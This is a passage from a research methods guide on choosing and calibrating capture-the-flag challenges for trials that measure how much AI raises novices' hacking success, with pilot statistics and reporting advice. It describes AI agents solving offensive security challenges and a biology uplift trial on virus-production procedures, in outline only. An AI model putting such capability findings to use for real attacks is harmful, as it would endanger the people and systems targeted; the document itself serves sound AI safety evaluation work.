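| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not stated |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The figures for the top 5 per cent may describe very few teams. If Hack The Box ranked each group separately, that tier contained only about six AI-assisted teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

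The multiple of 3.2 also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box divided the two solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few people solved. If AI-assisted teams solved one challenge 50 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, and human-only teams solved them 40 and 1 per cent of the time, the ratios would be 1.25 and 5. The average ratio would be 3.1, even though the AI-assisted teams would have solved only about a third more challenges per team.

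The results are simpler to describe in odds than in solve rates. AI-assisted teams solved 42.6 per cent of "very easy" challenges and 20.1 per cent of "easy" ones, compared with 19.1 and 5.9 per cent for human-only teams. Their odds of solving a challenge were about three times as high on the very easy challenges and four times as high on the easy ones. A constant fourfold increase in odds would raise the ratio of solve rates as challenges got harder. It could therefore explain the rise to 3.89 on medium challenges, the peak that Hack The Box emphasises, but the fall to 2.97 on hard challenges would need another explanation.

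These figures are close to the tripling assumed in the earlier sample-size calculations, but they don't measure uplift, because the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Teams that had built or configured an agent may have been more skilled or more motivated than the others. Hack The Box also doesn't describe any check that the human-only teams avoided AI. If some used it secretly, the true solve rates for unaided teams would be lower than reported.

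The speed comparison covers only teams that solved a challenge, so it has the same problem as the completion times described earlier, because AI may add slow teams that would otherwise have failed. Whether AI-assisted teams appear faster or slower also depends on the summary used. They were 1.4 times as fast overall by Hack The Box's medians, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams.

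Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the results because it sells security training to companies, and its report advises security executives to pay for AI-related training. This is a reason to rely more on the report's counts than on its headline multiples, though it does not make the counts wrong.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* describes the company's annual competition for business teams. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed each year, so the increase could partly reflect an easier set of challenges. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. Most of that drop came between 2024 and 2025, before the large increase in teams solving every challenge, so the two trends may have different causes.

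Fifty-four teams, including 17 of the top 25, registered accounts for AI agents in 2026. These accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of the flags. But if a player got an answer from a chatbot and submitted it personally, it would appear as a human solve, so the share of solves that involved AI was probably higher.

### Choosing and checking a record

A researcher should date a record by when people solved the challenge, not by when its author wrote it or when somebody added it to a collection. Agents may still be solving a practice challenge released in 2021. If the platform provides timestamps, the researcher can count only the solves before a cut-off date. Judging by picoCTF, the end of 2024 is a reasonable cut-off. The start of 2023 is more cautious, because the share of solves in the first 24 hours began to rise that year.

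For later events, the researcher should find out whether the rules banned AI, allowed it or required teams to register their agents. Kearns and colleagues report that platforms have begun to give organisers settings for permitting or restricting AI. The organisers may also be able to say how they enforced a ban and whether the log still includes solves from disqualified teams. A ban at an online event is weak evidence that people worked unaided, since nobody can see what runs on the players' computers. A supervised event in one room gives much better evidence.

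Researchers can look for signs of AI use by comparing an event with its earlier editions on figures such as first-solve times, the solve rate on hard challenges and newcomers' results. If all of these improve sharply in one year, researchers should suspect AI use even if the organisers banned it.

The timing of a team's solves can also suggest that it used AI. Anthropic entered Claude in a competition for technology companies in June 2025, and Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. But fast solves do not prove that a team used AI. In the AI vs. Humans competition of March 2025, some human teams matched the agents' speed, and the players told Petrov and Volkov that years of competing had made them familiar with the standard techniques.

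Teams that played in both an old and a new event cannot reliably link the two if they adopted AI in between. If AI tripled their odds of solving each challenge in the new event, the improvement would be modeled as lower challenge difficulty, and every difficulty estimate for that event would be 1.1 logits too low for unaided people.

Researchers could make a better comparison by giving some of the new event's challenges to a supervised group of known ability, working without AI. The difference between the group's results and the public record would show roughly how large a correction is needed. However, one correction may not suit every challenge. At NeuroGrid, the solve rate of AI-assisted teams ranged from 1.68 times the human-only rate in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding.

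Older solve records are mostly free of hidden AI use, but those competitors had older tools, so a control participant today might find the challenge easier than they did. Records from 2021 to 2024 are often a sensible compromise, provided the researcher checks whether new tools or write-ups have removed the challenge's main obstacle.

### The same new challenges for people and agents

Solve statistics from people working without AI, even if perfectly recorded, can predict only the control arm's results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* shows how differently AI agents can perform on the same tasks. Researchers at William & Mary and IBM ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges, so neither people nor agents could rely on published solutions. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in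 a CTF.

The researchers gave participants a chat assistant that used Claude models. They also tested four agent programs with each of three Claude models, allowing each combination up to three attempts per challenge. The best of the 12 combinations, a proprietary agent using Sonnet 4.5, would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

| Challenge | Human teams that solved it | Agent combinations that solved it | Best combination |
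|---|---|---|---|
| O3, logic | 44% | 11 of 12 (92%) | Solved |
| C1, cryptography | 63% | 4 of 12 (33%) | Solved |
| W2, web | 5% | 4 of 12 (33%) | Solved |
| R3, reverse engineering | 2% | 0 of 12 | Failed |

Human teams found C1 easier than O3, while the agents on average found it much harder. But that average includes weak models and programs with poor tools. The results by category imply that the four combinations of model and program that solved C1 were the ones that solved every cryptography challenge, and that the best combination was among them. A researcher testing the best combination would be wrong to conclude from the average that C1 was hard for it.

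The best agent solved all 12 challenges that at least two human teams had solved, and none of the other five. The human results therefore showed roughly where the agent's limit lay. Human solve rates on the 12 challenges ranged from 5 to 86 per cent, so differences in difficulty for humans below that limit did not affect the agent's result.

The human solve rates in this study are not control rates either, because participants could use AI. The agents' results also don't show how well people with AI would do. Participants often just pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. Of the tasks that participants gave the assistant and whose outcome was known, those with more experience of using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. The groups also differed in other ways, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

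A person can also help an agent do better. The developers of the best agent guided it on the five tasks it had failed, and it solved two of them. One was R3, where the agent had kept trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to study the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The results of an agent working alone are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well participants with AI will do.

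The size of a trial depends as much on the AI arm's solve rate as on the control arm's. Suppose the control rate is 44 per cent. By the earlier formula, each arm needs about 11 people if AI raises the rate to 92 per cent, about 53 if AI triples the odds and so raises it to 70 per cent, and nearly 1,100 if AI raises it only to 50 per cent. A researcher can use a competition record to help estimate the control rate, but cannot tell from it which of these sizes the trial needs.

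### Setting difficulty with one agent and testing another

Testing the tasks on AI beforehand is not enough if the experiment then uses a different system. For the AI vs. Humans competition, Petrov and Volkov tested an agent called React&Plan on older challenges and aimed for a set of which it would solve about half. The event had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that agents could complete without contacting another machine. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of them. (Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts five of eight.)

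React&Plan itself solved 14 of the 20 challenges. With so few challenges, that result is consistent with a true solve rate of 50 per cent, so the original estimate may have been about right for that agent. The larger error was expecting other agents to perform similarly. A rise from 50 to 95 per cent is 2.9 logits, far more than the prediction errors the trials considered earlier could tolerate.

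The same agent can also do much worse under different conditions. Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans but only 5 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse a week later. Most of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed the agent to handle. The two sets of challenges also differed in other ways.

AI performance on a fixed set of tasks can also change quickly. RAND found this when agents solved every challenge from its human trial in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both newer than the models in the trial, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

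If novices could use such an agent equally well, a trial on those challenges would need very few people. Four solves out of four with AI and none out of four without would be significant at the 5 per cent level under Fisher's exact test. But researchers would learn little from the trial that they had not learned from the agent's own runs. Because nearly everyone in the AI group would succeed, they could not tell whether a stronger model helped more, or which participants benefited most.

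### Checking the AI arm separately

The researcher therefore needs to estimate two solve rates for each candidate task, one for the control group and one for the AI group. The control estimate should be based on results for people without AI, adjusted for the study's participants and conditions. To estimate the AI group's rate, the researcher should start by running the system that participants will use, with the same model version, tools, network access and limits on time and spending.

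One run is not enough, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Ten runs give a rough estimate of the success rate. If all ten succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 69 to 100 per cent, and if none do, it runs from 0 to 31 per cent. The researcher should restore the target machine after every run. In RAND's re-test, one model used progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Participants could also benefit from each other's progress in this way.

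The runs are most informative when participants will use an agent that can do the whole task. If they will use a chatbot that only gives advice, someone with similar skills has to carry out its suggestions in the runs, because the difficulty may lie in asking the right question or getting a command to work. Even with an agent, some participants may struggle to install it or recognise when it is stuck.

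The researcher should do these checks shortly before the trial. RAND's human trial ended in January 2026, but its re-test measured what AI could do in April. If the provider replaces the model during the trial, the researcher should repeat the checks and record which participants used each version. Otherwise, a change in the AI could be mistaken for a difference between early and late participants.

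## Selecting, piloting and reporting a task set

Competition records can narrow a long list of challenges to a few plausible tasks, but they are too uncertain to justify starting a trial without further testing. A safer procedure is to convert each record into a predicted solve rate with a range, pilot the most promising challenges on people similar to the trial's participants, and fix the task set before the trial begins. The example in this section applies each step to a set of invented challenges.

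### Participants, sessions and target

Before looking at any challenge, the researcher has to decide who will take part, how long they will have and what control solve rate to aim for. In the example, the participants are undergraduates who have programmed for a year and never played in a CTF. Each will work alone on four challenges, one per four-hour session. The control arm can search the web but cannot use AI. With 97 people per arm, any control solve rate from 10 to 75 per cent is suitable if AI triples the odds of success.

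A skills test can describe participants more precisely than a phrase like "undergraduates who have programmed for a year". *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network-attack experiments described earlier admitted only people who passed a cybersecurity test. In the first round of recruitment, 27 of 45 people passed, and in the second, 73 of 103 did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's skill with an objective task before assigning them to groups. Including one or two spare challenges from the competition in the test gives a direct estimate of how far the participants are below the competing teams.

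### Gathering candidates and dropping the bad records

For each candidate, the researcher needs the challenge files, release time, submission log, number of active teams, difficulty rating and organisers' announcements. The researcher in the example finds eleven candidates, ten from a 48-hour event in 2023 with 400 active teams and one from another event.

Three of the challenges must be dropped. One challenge's server was down for an unknown number of hours, so neither its first-solve time nor its solve count is reliable. The challenge from the other event has only a solve count, with no record of how many teams took part. Searching for the third challenge's title brings up a full solution as the top result.

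Most old challenges have write-ups, so the researcher should check how easily a participant could find one during a session. Changing the title and story helps, but a participant may still find the solution by searching for a line of the source code.

### From a record to a predicted solve rate

Eight challenges remain, including Turnstile and Ledger from the earlier examples. The table shows their records and the solve rates the researcher predicts for the control arm.

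| Challenge | First solve | Solve rate, active teams | Author's rating | Predicted control rate | 80% range | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathervane | 2 min | 97% | Easy | 88% | 73–95% | Use for practice |
| Postbox | 4 min | 88% | Easy | 62% | 38–82% | Pilot |
| Lantern | 7 min | 80% | Easy | 47% | 25–71% | Pilot |
| Ledger | 75 min | 70% | Medium | 34% | 16–59% | Pilot |
| Carousel | 22 min | 66% | Medium | 30% | 14–54% | Pilot |
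| Almanac | 35 min | 50% | Medium | 18% | 8–38% | Pilot |
| Turnstile | 3 min | 35% | Easy | 11% | 3–35% | Pilot |
| Quarry | 190 min | 6% | Hard | 1% | 0.5–4% | Drop |

The researcher again assumes that the weaker participants are 1.5 logits below the typical team and ignores variation within each group. This lowers Carousel's solve rate from 66 to 30 per cent.

For most challenges, the range extends 1 logit on either side of the prediction, which the researcher believes gives it an 80 per cent chance of containing the true rate. The range has to cover errors in the 1.5-logit gap as well as anything peculiar to the challenge, such as how much teammates helped. Data from 400 teams make the competition's solve rate precise but don't reduce either source of error. If the gap is only a guess, 1 logit is probably too narrow.

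Turnstile's first-solve time and rating suggest that it is one of the easiest challenges, but only 35 per cent of teams solved it. The researcher finds no leak or repair in the announcements, and the write-ups confirm that the solution depends on one obscure fact. General ability may matter little on such a challenge, so the researcher widens the range to 1.5 logits on either side. The upper end, 35 per cent, is the solve rate expected if the undergraduates knew the fact as often as the teams did.

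Quarry is too hard even at the top of its range. Weathervane is probably too easy for the trial, but it makes a good practice task, since most participants will find a flag and learn how to submit it.

The researcher then selects tasks of varied difficulty from the rest. If every task had a predicted solve rate of 37 per cent and the participants turned out to be 2 logits weaker than expected, all the rates would fall to about 7 per cent. A task with a predicted rate of 66 per cent would fall to 21 per cent and still be useful. Varying the difficulty sacrifices some statistical power when the predictions are right, but makes a single mistake about the participants much less likely to ruin the trial.

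### Adding the pilot results

A pilot should reproduce the control arm's conditions, including its recruitment pool, machines and time limit. In the example, 15 people attempt four challenges each, so each of the six remaining challenges gets ten attempts.

If none of ten people solve a task, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its solve rate runs from 0 to 31 per cent, as it would for ten runs of an AI system. The task might be hopeless or close to the ideal difficulty. If the true rate were 10 per cent, all ten people would still fail 35 per cent of the time. The researcher would need 36 failures in 36 attempts to bring the upper end of the interval below 10 per cent.

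The competition record can make up for part of this shortage. One simple method treats the record as a number of imaginary attempts and adds the pilot's real attempts to them. Suppose the researcher decides that Carousel's record is worth ten attempts at its predicted rate of 30 per cent, or three solves and seven failures. Statisticians write this as Beta(3,7), a distribution that describes how likely each possible solve rate is.

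In the pilot, one person solves Carousel and nine fail. Adding these to the imaginary attempts gives

```
Beta(3 + 1, 7 + 9) = Beta(4, 16)
estimated solve rate = 4 / (4 + 16) = 20%
```

The 95 per cent interval runs from 6 to 40 per cent. The pilot alone would have given an estimate of 10 per cent, with an interval from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

### How much the record should count

The record's weight should depend on how well the researcher can predict this group's results from it, not on how many teams competed. Giving Carousel a weight of 400 because 400 teams played would make the pilot almost irrelevant.

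One way to choose the weight is to match the beta distribution's 80 per cent range to the one in the table. For Carousel, ten is a reasonable weight because Beta(3,7) has a range of 13 to 49 per cent, close to the table's 14 to 54 per cent. The same 1-logit error corresponds to a weight of about eight attempts when the predicted rate is 50 per cent and about 20 when it is 10 per cent. For simplicity, the researcher in the example uses ten throughout.

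A research group has better evidence for choosing a weight if it has already predicted solve rates for 20 tasks and then measured them, because it knows how large its errors usually are. A group without that experience should try several weights. For Carousel, a weight of five gives an estimate of 17 per cent and a weight of 20 gives 23 per cent, so the choice hardly matters. If the prediction from the record had been 60 per cent and all ten pilot participants had failed, the same two weights would give 20 and 40 per cent. The researcher should then investigate why the prediction and the pilot result disagree before averaging them.

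Lantern is such a case. Its predicted rate is 47 per cent, but nobody in the pilot solves it. The chance of this was only about 1.5 per cent, even allowing for the uncertainty in the prediction. The formula would give an estimate of 24 per cent, which is well inside the suitable range, so the researcher might keep the task.

Lantern requires a large mathematics package that regular cryptography players already have on their computers but the laboratory machine lacks. The screen recordings show all ten participants spending most of the session trying to install it or do without it. The competition and pilot results are therefore for different tasks, and averaging them makes no sense. The researcher installs the package and runs Lantern again with ten new people, four of whom solve it.

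| Challenge | Predicted rate | Pilot solves | Combined estimate | 80% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postbox | 62% | 7 of 10 | 66% | 52–79% | Keep |
| Ledger | 34% | 6 of 10 | 47% | 33–61% | Keep |
| Lantern, repaired | 47% | 4 of 10 | 44% | 30–58% | Keep |
| Carousel | 30% | 1 of 10 | 20% | 10–32% | Keep |
| Turnstile | 11% | 2 of 10 | 15% | 6–26% | Drop |
| Almanac | 18% | 1 of 10 | 14% | 5–25% | Hold in reserve |

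Turnstile's estimated solve rate is acceptable, but the two participants who solved it finished within 15 minutes, while the other eight made no progress in four hours. A trial using Turnstile would therefore mainly test whether the AI knows one fact. That might suit a study of how AI supplies missing knowledge, but the researcher in the example wants to measure help with hacking in general. There is about a one in three chance that Almanac's true solve rate is below 10 per cent, so the researcher is keeping it only as a reserve.

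The researcher should also compare the total number of solves in the pilot with the total predicted. Without Lantern, the predictions implied about 15 or 16 solves in 50 attempts, and the pilot produced 17. If the pilot had produced only five, the gap between the participants and the competing teams would probably be larger than the assumed 1.5 logits. The researcher should then increase the assumed gap and recalculate every prediction before combining it with the pilot results, because updating each task separately would correct only part of the error they share.

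### What happened in real pilots

*Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment* (Alasiri and Hasan) describes a pilot that led to major changes. Participants in the study tried to gain higher privileges on a simulated company system that contained real weaknesses and deliberate dead ends. The five pilot participants were senior doctoral students who had all published at leading security conferences, but they struggled to navigate the system, identify weaknesses and make progress in the limited time.

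The researchers added a video explaining the setup, clearer instructions, links to tutorials and a survey that gave hints during the session. They left the five pilot sessions out of the final analysis. In the main study, 9 of 20 participants reached the second stage.

That pilot could show that the original task was too hard, but it could not have predicted the main study's results. Fourteen of the 20 main participants had less than a year's experience in cybersecurity, so they were much weaker than the pilot group, and they had help that the pilot group lacked. After changes this large, a researcher should give any earlier record little weight and run a second pilot with people like the main participants.

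Some practical problems also remained after the pilot. Three of the 24 people who began the main study had setup or logging failures that made their sessions unusable, and others had trouble opening the terminal. Some found it hard to follow the survey in one window while attacking the system in another. Alasiri and Hasan suggest putting the hints inside the attack environment in future.

A biology trial shows how wrong a predicted control rate can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory procedures that model the production of a virus. About half had AI as well as the internet. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm would complete the three core tasks, nearly tripling the odds. The actual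 figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

The predicted odds for the control arm were 3.3 times the true odds, an error of 1.2 logits. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 per cent, which was closer but still implied nearly double the true odds. The researchers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, yet the procedures were considerably harder for novices than either had suggested.

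One of the three tasks, growing cells without contaminating them, was much easier than expected, and 55 per cent of the control arm completed it. Assuming less able participants would have improved the prediction for the whole sequence but worsened it for that task. Hong and colleagues conclude that realistic estimates may need larger pilots. This result also supports piloting every task, since a group can do better than expected on one and worse on another.

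*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot of a draft protocol with volunteers and concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work and abandon statistical power and formal hypothesis tests. Description is valuable, particularly in a small study, and researchers have good reason to record more behaviour when a pilot reveals something unexpected. But people who use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release will still want to know how much it raises the chance of success. Descriptive studies also need calibrated tasks, because a task that stops everyone at the first step leaves little behaviour to describe.

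### Keeping pilot participants out of the trial

Pilot participants should not take part in the trial, because they have already seen the tasks. Someone who failed Carousel in the pilot may have worked out the answer afterwards. The researcher should ask pilot participants not to discuss the challenges, and preferably recruit them from a different class or city than the trial participants, provided the two groups have similar skills.

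Pilot results should stay out of the main analysis even if the tasks did not change. The researcher chose the tasks partly because of those results, so including them would let the same chance variation affect both the selection and the analysis. A challenge that happened to get four solves in ten attempts is more likely to be kept than an equally difficult one that got none. Solve rates in the trial will therefore tend to be further from the target range than those in the pilot. Combining the pilot results with the competition record reduces this problem, because it pulls unusually high and low solve rates towards the predicted rate.

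### Two versions of a task

Some experiments have each participant work both with and without AI. This removes much of the variation between people, but nobody can attempt the same challenge afresh twice, so the researcher needs two versions of similar difficulty.

*SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this in a study of attackers' biases. Participants attempted ten time-limited challenges, in pairs with similar objectives but different details. Each participant got one challenge in a pair with a feature meant to trigger a bias and the other without it. The team reversed the order for half the participants.

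*Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in five studies in which people performed each trial twice. The researchers used language models to generate different files for each version so that the second would not look familiar. New files can prevent participants from reusing the first version's answer while leaving the method unchanged, so a participant may still solve the second version faster because of practice.

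Versions with similar designs can still differ in difficulty, so the researcher should also have half the participants use AI on version A and the other half use it on version B. Suppose 50 per cent of people solve A without AI and 30 per cent solve B, and AI adds 15 percentage points to each. If everyone did A without AI and B with it, the solve rate would fall from 50 to 45 per cent and AI would appear harmful. If half the participants did the reverse, their solve rate would rise from 30 to 65 per cent. The average of the two changes, −5 and +35, is the true effect of 15 points. Balancing does not correct for what people learn from the AI and then apply to the version they attempt without it.

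The same approach works when participants have time for only some of the tasks. In the worked example, the researcher could pair Postbox with Carousel and Lantern with Ledger. The average control participant should solve 0.86 challenges in the first pair and 0.91 in the second.

### Using the same challenges in several studies

Shared challenges can link two studies in the same way that they link two competitions. If 30 per cent of the control arm solved Carousel in one study and 45 per cent did in another with the same rules, the second group was probably about 0.65 logits stronger on that kind of task. Researchers could then allow for this difference when comparing uplift. With 100 people in each control arm, the estimate of the difference from one shared challenge has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. With several such anchor challenges spread across categories, researchers can also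 tell whether one group was stronger generally or only knew more cryptography.

The shared challenges must stay the same in every relevant respect. Denker and colleagues report that the SaikoCTF team slightly revised two types of task after the first of its four online events, so it could not pool the first event's results for those tasks with the later ones. The team also could not combine results from its online events with those from its conference and in-person events, because the challenges differed in length and details.

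Keeping a task set unchanged also allowed Sperisen and colleagues to compare AI agents directly with the people in the RAND trial.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) lists standardised task libraries among the solutions that uplift researchers are beginning to adopt. Such a library would have to restrict access to its challenges, since a published solution could reach participants and the AI's training data. It could still publish each challenge's category, time limit and control results, and share the files with other researchers on request.

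### Fixing and reporting the set

Before the first trial session, the researcher should register the four tasks, their time limits and scoring rules, the predicted solve rates and the reserve task. The researcher should also have run the trial's AI system on every task, including the reserve, by then. Registration prevents anyone from quietly replacing a task or adjusting a prediction once results arrive.

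To judge the calibration, a reader of the final report needs:

- the participants' background, how the researcher recruited them, and their scores on any skills test
- the time available for each task, the tools on the machine, the rules on web access, and the pay
- each challenge's source and date, and whether competitors could use AI
- the first-solve time and how the researcher measured it, the solve count with the number and type of teams behind it, and the rating with the name of whoever assigned it
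- the candidates that the researcher rejected, with reasons
- the predicted control rate and range for each task, including the assumed gap between teams and participants and the weight given to the record
- the number of pilot attempts and solves, who the pilot participants were, and what the researcher changed afterwards
- the control arm's actual solve rates and times, with unfinished attempts included as censored times.

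*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report all pilot findings and the resulting changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that a report should make clear what the experiment lacked the power to show. For the worked example, the report might state that Carousel's control rate had about a 12 per cent chance of falling below 10 per cent, in which case a tripling of the odds would be hard to detect.

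Most of this fits in one line per task. Carousel's entry could read: "264 of 400 active teams; first solve 22 minutes after release; rated medium by its author; predicted 30% (14–54%); pilot 1 of 10; revised prediction 20% (10–32%); control arm 17 of 97." A reader can see that the control arm's solve rate, 18 per cent, was close to the revised prediction.

A reader can also check the predictions across the whole set. Of four 80 per cent ranges, about three should contain the true rate. If the control arm does worse than predicted on every task, the researcher probably overestimated the participants. If some predicted rates are far too high and others far too low, the records were also a poor guide to which tasks were harder. Publishing these errors would help other researchers decide how far to rely on their own records.

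### Signs of trouble during the trial

Monitoring the control arm's solves can show early that a prediction was wrong. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting numerical thresholds in advance that would trigger a review or a pause, and keeping a dated log of every decision. Someone outside the analysis team should count the solves, so that the researchers do not see how the two arms compare.

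For Carousel, the threshold could be no solves among the first 30 control participants. Given the revised prediction and its uncertainty, this had about a 2 per cent chance. One solve or none had about a 7 per cent chance, so a single solve would be a weaker reason for a review.

Solve times can reveal problems that solve counts don't. If many people find the flag within a few minutes, they may have found a shortcut or a published solution. If many solves come in the last half-hour, the time limit is probably excluding people who were close to finishing. A solve rate that climbs from week to week, while new participants score the same on the skills test, suggests that people are passing on answers. In the control arm, a sudden rise could also come from secret use of AI. Alasiri and Hasan found from recordings that most of their participants used AI tools, including AI-generated answers in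 search results.

The researcher should repair a broken server or a missing tool immediately and record which sessions it affected. Changing the difficulty of a working task is riskier. Hong and colleagues found a reasonable compromise when few participants passed their opening test of accurate pipetting. On the second day, they added an easier threshold that let participants move on to the next tasks, but still counted only the original threshold as success.

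After the trial ended, they also lowered the threshold for producing virus particles, because the materials they had supplied limited how much anyone could make. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not choose a threshold that favoured either arm. In a CTF trial, researchers could similarly give credit for an intermediate step already recorded in the logs, as long as they decide this without seeing the results by arm and report the original score alongside the new one.
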